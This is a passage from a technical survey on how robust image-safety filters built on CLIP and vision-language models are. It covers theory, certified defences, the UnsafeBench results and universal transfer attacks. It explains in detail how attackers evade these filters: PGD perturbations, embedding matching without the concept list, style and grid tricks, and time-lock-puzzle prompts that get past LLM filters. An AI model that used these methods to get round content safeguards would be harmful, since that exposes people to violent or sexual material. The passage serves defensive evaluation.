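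Later work has added cases without closing this gap. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the argument to a common type of image network, but with random weights. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates the theorems by how they define an adversarial example. Some, like that of Shafahi and colleagues, include any nearby image that gets a different label, while others include only those that get a wrong label. An evader needs a wrong label, because a violent photograph altered until it is harmless is of no use to them.

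One result doesn't require knowing the distribution of images, because it relies on noise that the tester adds. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies a theorem about Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to the set of images that a classifier gets wrong. If 1% of the noisy copies of an image are in that set, at least half of all the copies are within 2.33σ of an image in the set, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.1, the noise has a length of about 39, but for at least half of the copies the nearest error is within 0.23. A classifier that occasionally makes mistakes under heavy noise therefore also makes mistakes very close to the noisy images. This holds for any real encoder, and an operator can measure the error rate.

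### Why a tampering detector gives limited help

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered images and classifying them correctly are equivalent tasks, apart from a difference in computing time and a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Detection seems easier because it only requires noticing that something is wrong with an image, not working out what the image originally showed.

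Suppose that a detector is robust at distance ε: it labels an original image correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. One can build from it a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the incoming one for any that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

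The search always succeeds when the attacker has changed the image by at most ε/2, because the original image is within the search radius and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives any other image within ε/2 a different label.

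The construction does not give anyone a usable classifier, because its search step, for a neural network, means solving a problem that no known method can solve in reasonable time. A detector might therefore in principle be practical even if the matching classifier is not. Tramèr doubts that this explains the strong results that designers report, because lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. He admits that the question is open.

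He used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported figures implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One detector for small photographs was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best real one reached 30%. Where designers had proved their figures, the two tasks matched closely, with 39% for a classifier at a cap of 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255. An operator who adds a tampering detector can therefore hope to withstand changes about twice as large as without one, and has reason to distrust claims of much more. The proof doesn't extend to stickers and other patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't behave like a distance.

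### Computational limits on filtering

Other theoretical work examines filters that have less computing power than the system they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that screen a language model's prompts or answers. Its main theorem is that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

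In the proof, the attacker hides the harmful request behind a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a fixed number of steps and cannot be sped up without secret information. The standard puzzle is to square a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. The attacker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but everyone else has to do all t squarings. The attacker encrypts the request with the answer to the puzzle and encodes the result in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it, but the filter does not.

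The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the model decodes and follows such messages. Ball and colleagues built the model for the proof and call its behaviour contrived, but they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts. Further theorems show that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key, attacks can evade any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation.

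Ball and colleagues' theorem about answers applies even to filters that run for longer than the model, but they construct both the model and the definition of harm to prove it. They note that a filter for answers is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. The results therefore have little bearing on a filter for uploaded pictures, because a violent photograph harms people who can see what it shows without solving any puzzle. The theorems are more relevant to a small filter in front of a large image generator or chatbot, where the model may be able to interpret a request that the filter can't. They do not show that any existing generator can be attacked in this way.

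### Certified robustness

The results so far describe what attackers can do. A certificate helps the defender by proving that no change to a particular image within a given radius can alter the filter's decision. This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Adversarial training, which Croce and colleagues applied to CLIP, gives no such proof.

The most direct way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the embedding can change. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, trained an encoder whose embedding never moves further than the image does, measured in Euclidean distance. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. If all embeddings have length 1, the similarity score cannot change by more than the length of the change to the image:

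|cos(f(x + δ), c) − cos(f(x), c)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

In the earlier worked example, the man aiming a pistol scored 0.95 against a threshold of 0.85. With this kind of encoder, no change shorter than 0.10 could get that picture past the filter. The certificate takes almost no computation, since it needs only the score and the threshold. However, 0.10 is less than 1% of the maximum length of 12.2 that a cap of 8/255 allows. An operator also cannot apply the method to an existing CLIP encoder. Ghazanfari and colleagues had to train a new network to imitate the embeddings of a similarity measure built partly on CLIP.

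Randomised smoothing works with any encoder. The filter makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer and p_B is the share for the runner-up. With only two answers, block and pass, this simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

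Suppose that σ is 0.25 and the filter blocks 99% of the noisy copies. Then R = 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The proof is based on the worst filter that would still block 99% of the copies, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image by a distance r towards this boundary lowers the blocked share to Φ(2.33 − r/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. The share stays above one half as long as r is less than 2.33σ, which equals R. The same geometry places errors close to noisy images, but here it is used to guarantee a minimum distance to errors.

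A radius of 0.58 is small. A change of that length, spread evenly over 150,528 values, moves each one by less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value at the same 99% would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5.2, which is more than five times the range from black to white and would wipe out the picture. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were correct with a certificate for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. The extra noise needed for the larger radii also reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

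CLIP does worse when an operator adds smoothing without retraining, because its training images were mostly clean. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* that CLIP's certified accuracy dropped considerably as the noise increased. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 67 seconds, while SafeCLIP's comparison takes a third of a millisecond. Storing the embeddings of the noisy copies cut the time to 1.44 seconds for each new phrase, but the first pass is still slow. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that smoothing alone raised CLIP's average robust accuracy from 4.0% to 24.7% at a distance of 0.5 but left it vulnerable at 1.0. Removing the noise with an image generator before classification worked better.

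*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies the embedding itself. The method averages the embeddings of many noisy copies of an image. The paper proves a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the averaged embedding of the attacked image and the original embedding. The researchers also trained an add-on that removes noise from the image before encoding and corrects the embedding afterwards. The table gives the share of test images for which the cosine similarity is guaranteed to stay above 0.5, with σ = 0.5.

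| Encoder | Change of length 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.6% | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP with add-on | 99.5% | 94.3% | 37.2% | 9.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 51.8% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| SigLIP 2 with add-on | 99.7% | 98.1% | 56.4% | 19.4% |

SigLIP 2 is a newer encoder pair of the same general type. The guarantees are conservative, since real attacks on the protected encoders succeeded only with larger changes than the guarantees cover.

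Even so, a similarity of 0.5 to the original embedding protects a filter very little. Xia and colleagues give a formula for the similarity to a fixed target, such as a stored concept. If the original scored a against the concept, and the attacked embedding keeps a similarity of γ to the original, the new score can be as low as

γa − √((1 − γ²)(1 − a²))

With a = 0.25, a typical CLIP score for a picture and its caption, and γ = 0.5, the score could fall to −0.71. Keeping it above a threshold of 0.23 would require a γ of at least 0.9998. A filter that compares new images with stored ones starts from a higher score for near copies, so it can tolerate a lower γ. With a = 0.95 and γ = 0.9, the score cannot fall below about 0.72.

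### What a certificate does not cover

All these certificates cover only pixel changes up to a certain Euclidean length, and many simple edits are far longer than any certified radius. Putting a white sticker of 50 by 50 pixels on a black background alters 5% of a 224 by 224 image, and the change has a length of about 87. Added writing, a crop or a wide border can produce just as large a change. Researchers have developed separate certificates for patches, but a guarantee for small changes across the whole image does not cover patches.

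Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, make the same criticism of pixel certificates and try to certify changes of meaning instead. They describe a change with two phrases, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", and rotate the image's embedding in the plane that contains both phrases' embeddings. Because CLIP's decision depends only on similarities, they can calculate exactly where the label changes. In one example the label stayed "gyoza" for 77% of the way and then changed to "samosa". An operator could use this method to look for variations of a weapon that a filter would miss. But the proof covers only variations that someone thought to describe, and it applies to the rotated embedding, which may differ from the embedding of a real photograph of a triangular gyoza.

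A certificate for one image guarantees that the filter will give the same result for slightly altered copies of it. The certificate doesn't extend to a different picture of the same thing, and the result it covers may be wrong. If the filter passes a newly made violent picture, a certificate for that picture guarantees that slightly altered copies will pass too.

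## Laboratory attacks with full knowledge of the filter

The theory allows for both fragile and sturdy encoders, so the only way to find out how well an existing filter holds up is to attack it. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) attacked seven image classifiers, including the Stable Diffusion filter and LAION's detector of sexual images, using full knowledge of each one. They also measured how often the classifiers misclassify unaltered images, since an evader can exploit those errors without any mathematics.

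### The images and the classifiers

Qu and colleagues took their definition of harm from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, which has 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, political content, public and personal health, and spam. With some help from a language model, they turned the definitions into 158 search terms. Their searches returned 5,815 web images from LAION-5B and 7,117 images from Lexica, a gallery of pictures that people had made with generators such as Stable Diffusion.

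Two of the researchers labelled each image independently, and a third voted where they disagreed. They set aside 2,786 images that they couldn't judge, such as blurry ones, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images. The labels are partly a matter of opinion. The 2025 version of the study reports 78% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.697, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first version (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gave a kappa of 0.47 for the same number of images. Some of the classifiers' errors are therefore on images that people also disagree about. The search terms also make this a hard test, because safe images that turn up in a search for harmful content often resemble unsafe ones.

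Four of the classifiers use CLIP. The Stable Diffusion filter compares an image with stored concepts, and the LAION detector has a trained head. The third, Q16, compares each image with two text embeddings, one for morally positive and one for morally negative pictures. Its developers started with the embeddings of two ordinary phrases and adjusted them until they best separated 2,941 labelled images. The fourth, MultiHeaded, adds five small heads to CLIP, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, and its developers trained it on 800 AI-made pictures. A fifth classifier, NudeNet, is a smaller network trained from scratch on about 160,000 images to recognise nudity, and it does not use CLIP.

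The other three are vision-language models: the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues showed each model the image three times, each time with a differently worded instruction to classify it. A small language model sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and the majority label became the final classification.

### Accuracy on unaltered images

Qu and colleagues report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. The Stable Diffusion filter scored 0.785 on sexual images. If it had equal numbers of misses and false alarms, it would have missed 21.5% of the sexual images, and 21.5% of the images it flagged would have been harmless. The table gives the scores for sexual images, which Q16 does not try to detect.

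| Classifier | All images | Real images | AI-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LAION detector | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.596 |

The Stable Diffusion filter was built to check AI-made pictures, yet it did worse on them than on real ones. Training data probably explains part of the pattern in the other rows. The LAION detector and NudeNet were trained on real images and were less accurate on AI-made ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on AI-made images and did better on those.

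The LAION detector's score is poor compared with the 98% to 99% that Croce and colleagues measured for the same detector, probably because the test images were different. A filter can separate pornography from neutral pictures almost perfectly and still often misclassify the borderline images that a search for sexual terms returns.

Other kinds of harm were harder to detect. Q16, which covers nine of the 11 categories, scored 0.784 on shocking images but only 0.475 on harassment and 0.483 on self-harm. It scored 0.533 on hateful images, the highest of any classifier, but missed 30.6% of them and flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images but flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. Both models classified the same 58 hateful images as safe, including some with tattooed swastikas and a well-known antisemitic caricature.

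GPT-4V was the best classifier overall, but at the time it took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify a thousand images. That made it impractical for very large collections, and many researchers preferred to combine Q16 with NudeNet, blocking an image if either one flagged it. Together they scored 0.665 on the categories they cover.

### Artistic style and grid layouts

Qu and colleagues investigated why some classifiers did worse on AI-made images. They grouped the misclassified images by their CLIP embeddings and looked at the most typical image in each group. Among the AI-made images, the two features that stood out were an artistic style and a grid layout. The classifiers let through explicit nudity or violence in an artistic style, though they rarely missed realistic nudity in the real images. The grids contained four or nine smaller images, a common output format for image generators.

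Qu and colleagues tested both features directly. They chose 40 realistic images, half sexual and half violent, that the LAION detector, NudeNet or Q16 had classified correctly. They used an image generator to make six versions of each in a painted style, from faint to strong, and made three more as grids with increasing numbers of tiles. After checking by hand that the painted versions still showed the same thing, they kept 17 of the originals and their 153 variations. The share of correct classifications generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grids grew larger.

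The experiment is small, and some decline was likely because it used only originals that the classifier had got right. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only fall. It tended to fall further with stronger styles and larger grids, which is better evidence that these features matter. The experiment did not include the Stable Diffusion filter, which had shown a similar gap between real and AI-made images. Qu and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if its content was unsafe, whatever the style. They leave open whether that definition suits every operator, since some may not want to block a painted nude.

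Neither change requires the attacker to optimise anything or to know what an embedding is. Both far exceed the usual perturbation budgets. Newer classifiers still make errors on unaltered images. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* that various classifiers, including the general models GPT-4o and Gemini, misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images in a large synthetic collection.

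### Attacks within a small pixel budget

Qu and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so every classifier started at 100%, however low its ordinary accuracy. They drew 500 of these images at random, altered each one and counted how many the classifier still got right, then repeated this twice with new draws and averaged the results. They left out GPT-4V because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to its gradients.

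The cap was 0.01 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. That is about 2.5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and about a third of the 8/255 that Croce and colleagues allowed. Within this cap, each image received four kinds of change:

- Random Gaussian noise, which uses no knowledge of the classifier.
- The single-step fast gradient sign method.
- PGD, with at most 100 steps.
- DeepFool, also with at most 100 steps. It repeatedly estimates where the boundary between the two labels lies and moves the image just far enough to cross it.

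The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the figure for real images first and the figure for AI-made images second.

| Classifier | Random noise | Single step | PGD | DeepFool | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 100 / 99.9 | 60.3 / 35.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.7 / 6.9 | 41.3 / 35.5 |
| Q16 | 100 / 99.9 | 49.7 / 31.3 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 17.0 / 11.5 | 41.7 / 35.7 |
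| MultiHeaded | 100 / 99.9 | 70.7 / 47.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 32.1 / 15.7 | 50.7 / 40.8 |
| LAION detector | 99.9 / 99.9 | 60.3 / 45.1 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 42.3 / 32.5 | 50.7 / 44.4 |
| NudeNet | 100 / 100 | 10.5 / 7.6 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 9.2 / 8.2 | 29.9 / 29.0 |
| LLaVA | 94.5 / 95.9 | 78.4 / 64.8 | 71.2 / 58.7 | 45.8 / 46.9 | 72.5 / 66.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5 / 99.9 | 62.1 / 64.8 | 47.2 / 56.5 | 16.3 / 32.4 | 56.3 / 63.4 |

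Random noise barely affects the four CLIP-based filters, but PGD defeats them almost completely, as expected when many small coordinated changes add up. A robust accuracy of 0.2% means that the filter classified one image in 500 correctly under attack. The Stable Diffusion filter classified none correctly in any of the draws.

The samples contained both harmful and harmless images, so the figures combine misses with false alarms. This hardly matters for the CLIP-based filters, because so few images survived the attack that it must have caused both kinds of error.

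These results are for the classifier alone. A real platform may shrink or compress an upload before checking it, which can damage such a fine pattern. *UnsafeBench* does not test this. These steps would probably slow a well-informed attacker only a little, since the attacker could allow for compression, as Athalye and colleagues did.

### What the averages hide

Qu and colleagues compare the classifiers mainly by the average of the four columns. For the CLIP-based filters it ranges from 35.5% to 50.7%, which suggests that they withstand a third to a half of attacks. For the Stable Diffusion filter on real images, the calculation is

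(100 + 60.3 + 0.0 + 4.7) / 4 = 41.3%

Random noise, which isn't really an attack, contributes 25 of those 41 points, and the single-step method contributes another 15. An attacker who can run PGD has no reason to use either. A test against an informed attacker should count the worst result for each image, which gives 0%.

The average also affects the study's conclusion that the CLIP-based filters are more robust than NudeNet, and Qu and colleagues recommend building future classifiers on large pre-trained models. The difference comes mostly from the single-step attack, under which NudeNet keeps about 10% of the real images and the CLIP-based filters keep 50% to 71%. Under DeepFool, NudeNet does better than the Stable Diffusion filter. Under PGD with a cap of 0.01, all the filters fail, so the choice between them makes no difference to an attacker who uses it. The CLIP-based filters may well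 need a somewhat larger change before they fail, which repeating PGD with smaller caps would show.

AI-made images are easier to attack than real ones, but the difference only helps an attacker whose method is weak. With the single-step method, the Stable Diffusion filter's robust accuracy was 60.3% on real images and 35.3% on AI-made ones, while PGD reduced its accuracy to zero on both. Qu and colleagues plausibly attribute the single-step difference to lower confidence, since the classifiers tend to place AI-made images closer to the decision boundary, where the same amount of change raises their error more.

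Knowing what a filter checks also helped attackers in a separate experiment on image-editing models. In *AdvI2I*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2024) adapted an image attack to a concept-embedding check, which raised the attack's success rate against that check from 18.0% to 70.5% on one model and from 10.5% to 72.0% on another.

### Whether vision-language classifiers are more robust

Under PGD, LLaVA's robust accuracy was 71.2% on real images and 58.7% on AI-made ones, while that of the CLIP-based filters was close to zero. Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers based on vision-language models are more robust, which would mean that an operator could improve security by paying for a larger model. But a weak attack can also produce high robust accuracy, and several of the figures suggest that this happened here.

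Attacking LLaVA is more complicated than attacking a filter with two outputs, because LLaVA answers in words. Pushing it away from its first answer might produce a sentence about something else. Qu and colleagues therefore chose a target answer with the opposite label and adjusted the image to make that answer more likely. They counted the attack as a success when the small language model that sorts the replies assigned the opposite label to the new reply.

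The clearest warning sign is that DeepFool beat PGD against LLaVA and InstructBLIP. LLaVA still classified 45.8% of the real images correctly under DeepFool, against 71.2% under PGD, and InstructBLIP 16.3%, against 47.2%. DeepFool also did better on AI-made images. DeepFool looks for a small change that just crosses the decision boundary, whereas PGD can make changes as large as the cap allows, so a well-run PGD should do at least about as well under the same cap. PGD did far better than DeepFool against all four CLIP-based filters. Against LLaVA, it missed many successful changes that DeepFool found within the same cap.

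PGD's extra steps also helped little against LLaVA. Going from one step to as many as 100 lowered the model's accuracy on real images by only 7 points, from 78.4% to 71.2%, while the same increase took the Stable Diffusion filter's accuracy from 60.3% to zero. The gradients for LLaVA may have been misleading, the steps badly sized, or the objective poorly matched to the goal. A poorly matched objective is plausible because the attack optimised for one particular answer, although any reply with the opposite meaning would have counted as a success. Tramèr and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in several of the defences they broke.

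Without an attack, LLaVA was slightly less stable than the filters. Random noise within the cap changed its classification of 5.5% of the real images, compared with at most 0.1% for the CLIP-based filters.

The published figures put only loose limits on LLaVA's true robustness. An attacker would try every method on each image, so the correct figure for real images can't be higher than the 45.8% measured against DeepFool. It could be much lower, even zero, because the success rates of the single-step method, PGD and DeepFool (21.6%, 28.8% and 54.2%) add up to more than 100%, so together they could have fooled LLaVA on every image. The methods probably succeeded on many of the same images, but the averages don't show how many.

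An obvious starting point for a stronger attack would be CLIP's image encoder, which LLaVA uses to process images. The four failed filters depend on the same type of network. An attacker could try to make the encoder's output resemble that of a harmless picture, much as Tramèr and colleagues matched a classifier's scores to those of an ordinary image, instead of working backwards from the wording of a reply. Whether this would fool the rest of the model would need to be tested. LLaVA's 71% shows only that one version of PGD often failed against it. Even the ranking depends on the attack. Under DeepFool, LLaVA kept 45.8% of the real images and the LAION detector 42.3%, while InstructBLIP kept fewer than either.

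The most striking robustness result in the study is for a model that Qu and colleagues trained themselves, part of a set of tools they call PerspectiveVision. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of their labelled images using LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On unaltered images from six collections, the model had an F1 score of 0.836, slightly ahead of GPT-4V's 0.830. Under PGD, it kept 92.6% of its correct answers on the held-out *UnsafeBench* images and 88.6% on a separate set of AI-made pictures. Under DeepFool, it kept 93.6% and 88.4%.

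Qu and colleagues credit the model's resistance to the variety of AI-made images in its training data. That would be surprising, because they did not train it on attacked images, which was the only approach whose reported accuracy held up in the earlier tests of defences. Training also taught the model to reply in a fixed format that names a safety status and a category, and it may have made the model more confident. Either change could make an attack written for the original LLaVA less effective. PGD improved on the single-step method by only 3.4 points on the held-out images, from 96.0% to 92.6%, much like its small gain on the original model.

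The four tests in the study support a narrower claim, that an attacker who runs these programs unchanged would have a hard time against the fine-tuned model, though not against the CLIP-based filters. Even if each test had fooled the model on entirely different images, about 81% of the held-out images would have survived all four. Someone who adapts the attack to the model might do much better, so the 92.6% is an upper limit.

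Qu and colleagues also trained a small head on CLIP with the same images they used to fine-tune LLaVA, but they report no attacks on it. The head scored 0.859 on the held-out images, slightly above the fine-tuned LLaVA's 0.844, although it did worse on the six collections together (0.771). If the head had failed as completely as the LAION detector, which has the same basic design, the training images could not be what made the fine-tuned LLaVA hard to attack.

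## Laboratory attacks with partial knowledge of the filter

Qu and colleagues had access to every part of the classifiers they attacked. Most operators keep some parts secret, and researchers have measured how much protection some of these secrets provide.

### Attacking the embedding without the concept list

A secret concept list looks like a serious obstacle, because an attacker who doesn't know the stored embeddings can't calculate the filter's similarity scores. With the encoder f, however, the attacker doesn't need those scores. He or she can match the harmful image x to a harmless picture y, much as Tramèr and colleagues matched class scores:

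maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(y)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

This objective does not include the concepts or thresholds. The filter calculates all its scores from the embedding, so an image with nearly the same embedding as a harmless picture gets nearly the same scores, whatever concepts are on the list. The same is true of a trained head, because its only input is also the embedding.

How close the match has to be depends on where the remaining difference points. Suppose that y has a similarity of b to a stored concept, and that the altered image reaches a similarity of γ to y. Its score against the concept is then at most

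γb + √((1 − γ²)(1 − b²))

With b = 0.10 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 0.41, which is above a threshold of 0.25. The score reaches that limit only if the whole remaining difference points straight at the concept. If the difference is perpendicular to the concept, the score is 0.095. The true score is probably in between, since the image was harmful to begin with and its embedding may still point partly towards the concept. At γ = 0.99 the limit drops to 0.24, so the image passes whichever way the difference points.

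Keeping thresholds secret mainly makes attacks less efficient, because an attacker who doesn't know where the boundary is has to change the image more than necessary to be confident of crossing it. Croce and colleagues attacked their filter without access to the stored images. Outsiders have since recovered the hidden concept list of a released filter, so such a list may not stay secret.

### Transfer between encoders

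Hiding the encoder makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to build it on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, that is, works on the hidden encoder too.

Similarity filters are a good target for attacks developed on substitute encoders. Many of them use the same few public encoders, so an attacker who tries the popular ones may well have an exact copy of the right one. Even encoders from different organisations were usually trained on similar web images by a similar method. An attacker can exploit this by looking for a change that works on several substitutes at once, since it is less likely to depend on any one encoder's quirks.

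The form of the attack that takes the least work is a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that works when added to many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described such patterns for image classifiers in 2017. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues published AdvCLIP, the first universal perturbation for CLIP. AdvCLIP is designed for an attacker who has the original encoder and lacks only the version that the operator has adapted for a particular task. This is much easier than attacking an unknown encoder. When other researchers later tried AdvCLIP's patterns on nine different CLIP encoders, classification accuracy fell by only about 3%.

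### X-Transfer

That comparison comes from Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, who set out to make a single pattern that works on unfamiliar images, unfamiliar encoders and unfamiliar tasks. Their objective is simple. For every image x and every substitute encoder fᵢ, they want the altered copy to have an embedding as different as possible from the original's:

minimise the average of cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)) over images and encoders, with |δ| ≤ 12/255 for every pixel value

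The pattern δ is the same for all images. The objective needs no labels or captions. It works for encoders with embeddings of different lengths because it only compares embeddings from the same encoder.

Using many substitutes is expensive if every step has to run all of them. Huang and colleagues therefore gathered pools of 16, 32 and 64 public encoders and used only a quarter of the pool at each step:

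1. Take a batch of images and add the current pattern to each.
2. Choose encoders from the pool, favouring those that the pattern has so far failed to fool and those that have had few turns.
3. Calculate the average similarity between the original and altered embeddings for the chosen encoders.
4. Adjust the pattern slightly to lower that average, and clip any value that exceeds the cap.

They tested the finished patterns on nine CLIP encoders and four vision-language models, and kept these encoders out of the pools. They measure success as the relative drop in a task's score, (clean score − attacked score) / clean score. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the success rate is 75%. The table gives success rates in per cent. The captioning rows use photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned images.

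| Task | One substitute | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, average of eight image collections | 48.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Zero-shot classification, ImageNet only | 31.2 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Finding the right text for an image | 42.3 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Finding the right image for a text | 34.5 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 65.8 |
| Captioning, OpenFlamingo | 34.1 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 53.3 |
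| Captioning, LLaVA | 9.4 | 21.0 | 24.2 | 29.6 |
| Captioning, MiniGPT-4 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 28.6 |
| Captioning, BLIP-2 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 52.9 | 64.1 |

The best earlier method reached 51.6% on the eight collections. One pattern made on ordinary image classifiers, with no CLIP encoder, reached 50.8%, so an attacker can do some damage without a substitute of the same type.

A larger pool nearly always helped, though with diminishing returns. Going from one encoder to 16 added 21 points to the classification average, and going from 16 to 64 added another 6. One exception was a test in which MiniGPT-4 answered questions about photographs taken by blind people, where success stayed between 4% and 7% for every pool.

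Huang and colleagues credit the method's success mainly to the rule that favours encoders the pattern has not yet fooled, but the variety of the pool seems to matter more in their results. A single substitute gave 48.4%, choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, and choosing them with the rule gave 69.2%. The type of substitute also matters, because patterns made on convolutional networks, an older design, worked badly against vision transformers, the design of most newer encoders. Patterns made on vision transformers did transfer to convolutional networks. Using MSCOCO photographs instead of ImageNet made little difference, with an average of 65.4%.

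The attack also takes little computation. With the pool of 16 encoders, using one per step took 0.3 days on one graphics processor and worked about as well as using all 16, which took 8 days. The attacker has to do this only once, and Huang and colleagues have published their patterns as a benchmark, so others can apply them without calculating a gradient.

### From a fooled encoder to a fooled filter

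None of the study's tasks involved a harm filter, so a 75.6% drop in classification accuracy doesn't mean that 75.6% of harmful images would get past one.

Random guessing is more accurate when there are fewer classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a relative drop of 87.6% from an accuracy of, say, 95% leaves about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With a filter that has two outputs, guessing is right half the time, so the same damage to the encoder would produce a much smaller relative drop.

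The objective only moves the altered embedding away from the original, but where it ends up also matters. When Huang and colleagues added one pattern to the pictures in several collections, OpenAI's largest standard CLIP encoder labelled 99.2% of the CIFAR-100 pictures as rays (the fish) and 30.7% of a set of scenes as cheese factories. To a human viewer, the pattern looks more like buildings with bits of unreadable text. On ImageNet, no single label was given to more than 18% of the pictures. If a filter compares an image only with harmful concepts, moving away from a harmful starting point should usually lower the score. If a filter chooses between harmful and neutral categories, as SafeCLIP does, a harmful image might end up in a different harmful category, and a harmless image might end up in a harmful one.

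The rest of the system can reduce an attack's effect on the encoder's output. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same CLIP image encoder, yet the strongest pattern lowered OpenFlamingo's captioning score by 53.3% and LLaVA's by 29.6%. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 also share an encoder, and their scores fell by 28.6% and 64.1%, respectively. A filter's thresholds and stored concepts could similarly weaken or strengthen an attack's effect.

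A second version of the attack moves every image towards a text description the attacker chooses, which is closer to what an evader would want. Huang and colleagues added this description to the list of classes and counted a success when the encoder matched the image to it rather than to any real class. With the pool of 64, the attack succeeded for 80.4% of images on average over the eight collections, and for 57.2% on ImageNet, where the description competed with 1,000 classes. An evader could choose a harmless description, so evading a CLIP-based filter this way is plausible, but confirming it would require tests on harmful images with a real set of thresholds.

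The cap of 12/255 is nearly five times the one in *UnsafeBench*. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which presents a newer universal attack, acknowledges that transfer remains limited when the budget is small. This would reassure an operator only if evaders had to hide their changes. When Huang and colleagues replaced the cap with a penalty on the overall size of the change, the average classification drop rose from 75.6% to 89.7%, and a version confined to a visible patch reached 96.0%. CLIP encoders with adversarial training withstood the capped pattern much better, with drops of 6.6% and 13.4%.

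### The shared direction in text embeddings

In *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings of several text encoders cluster around a common direction. This left some text filters open to universal suffixes, which are short additions that mislead the filter whatever text they follow.

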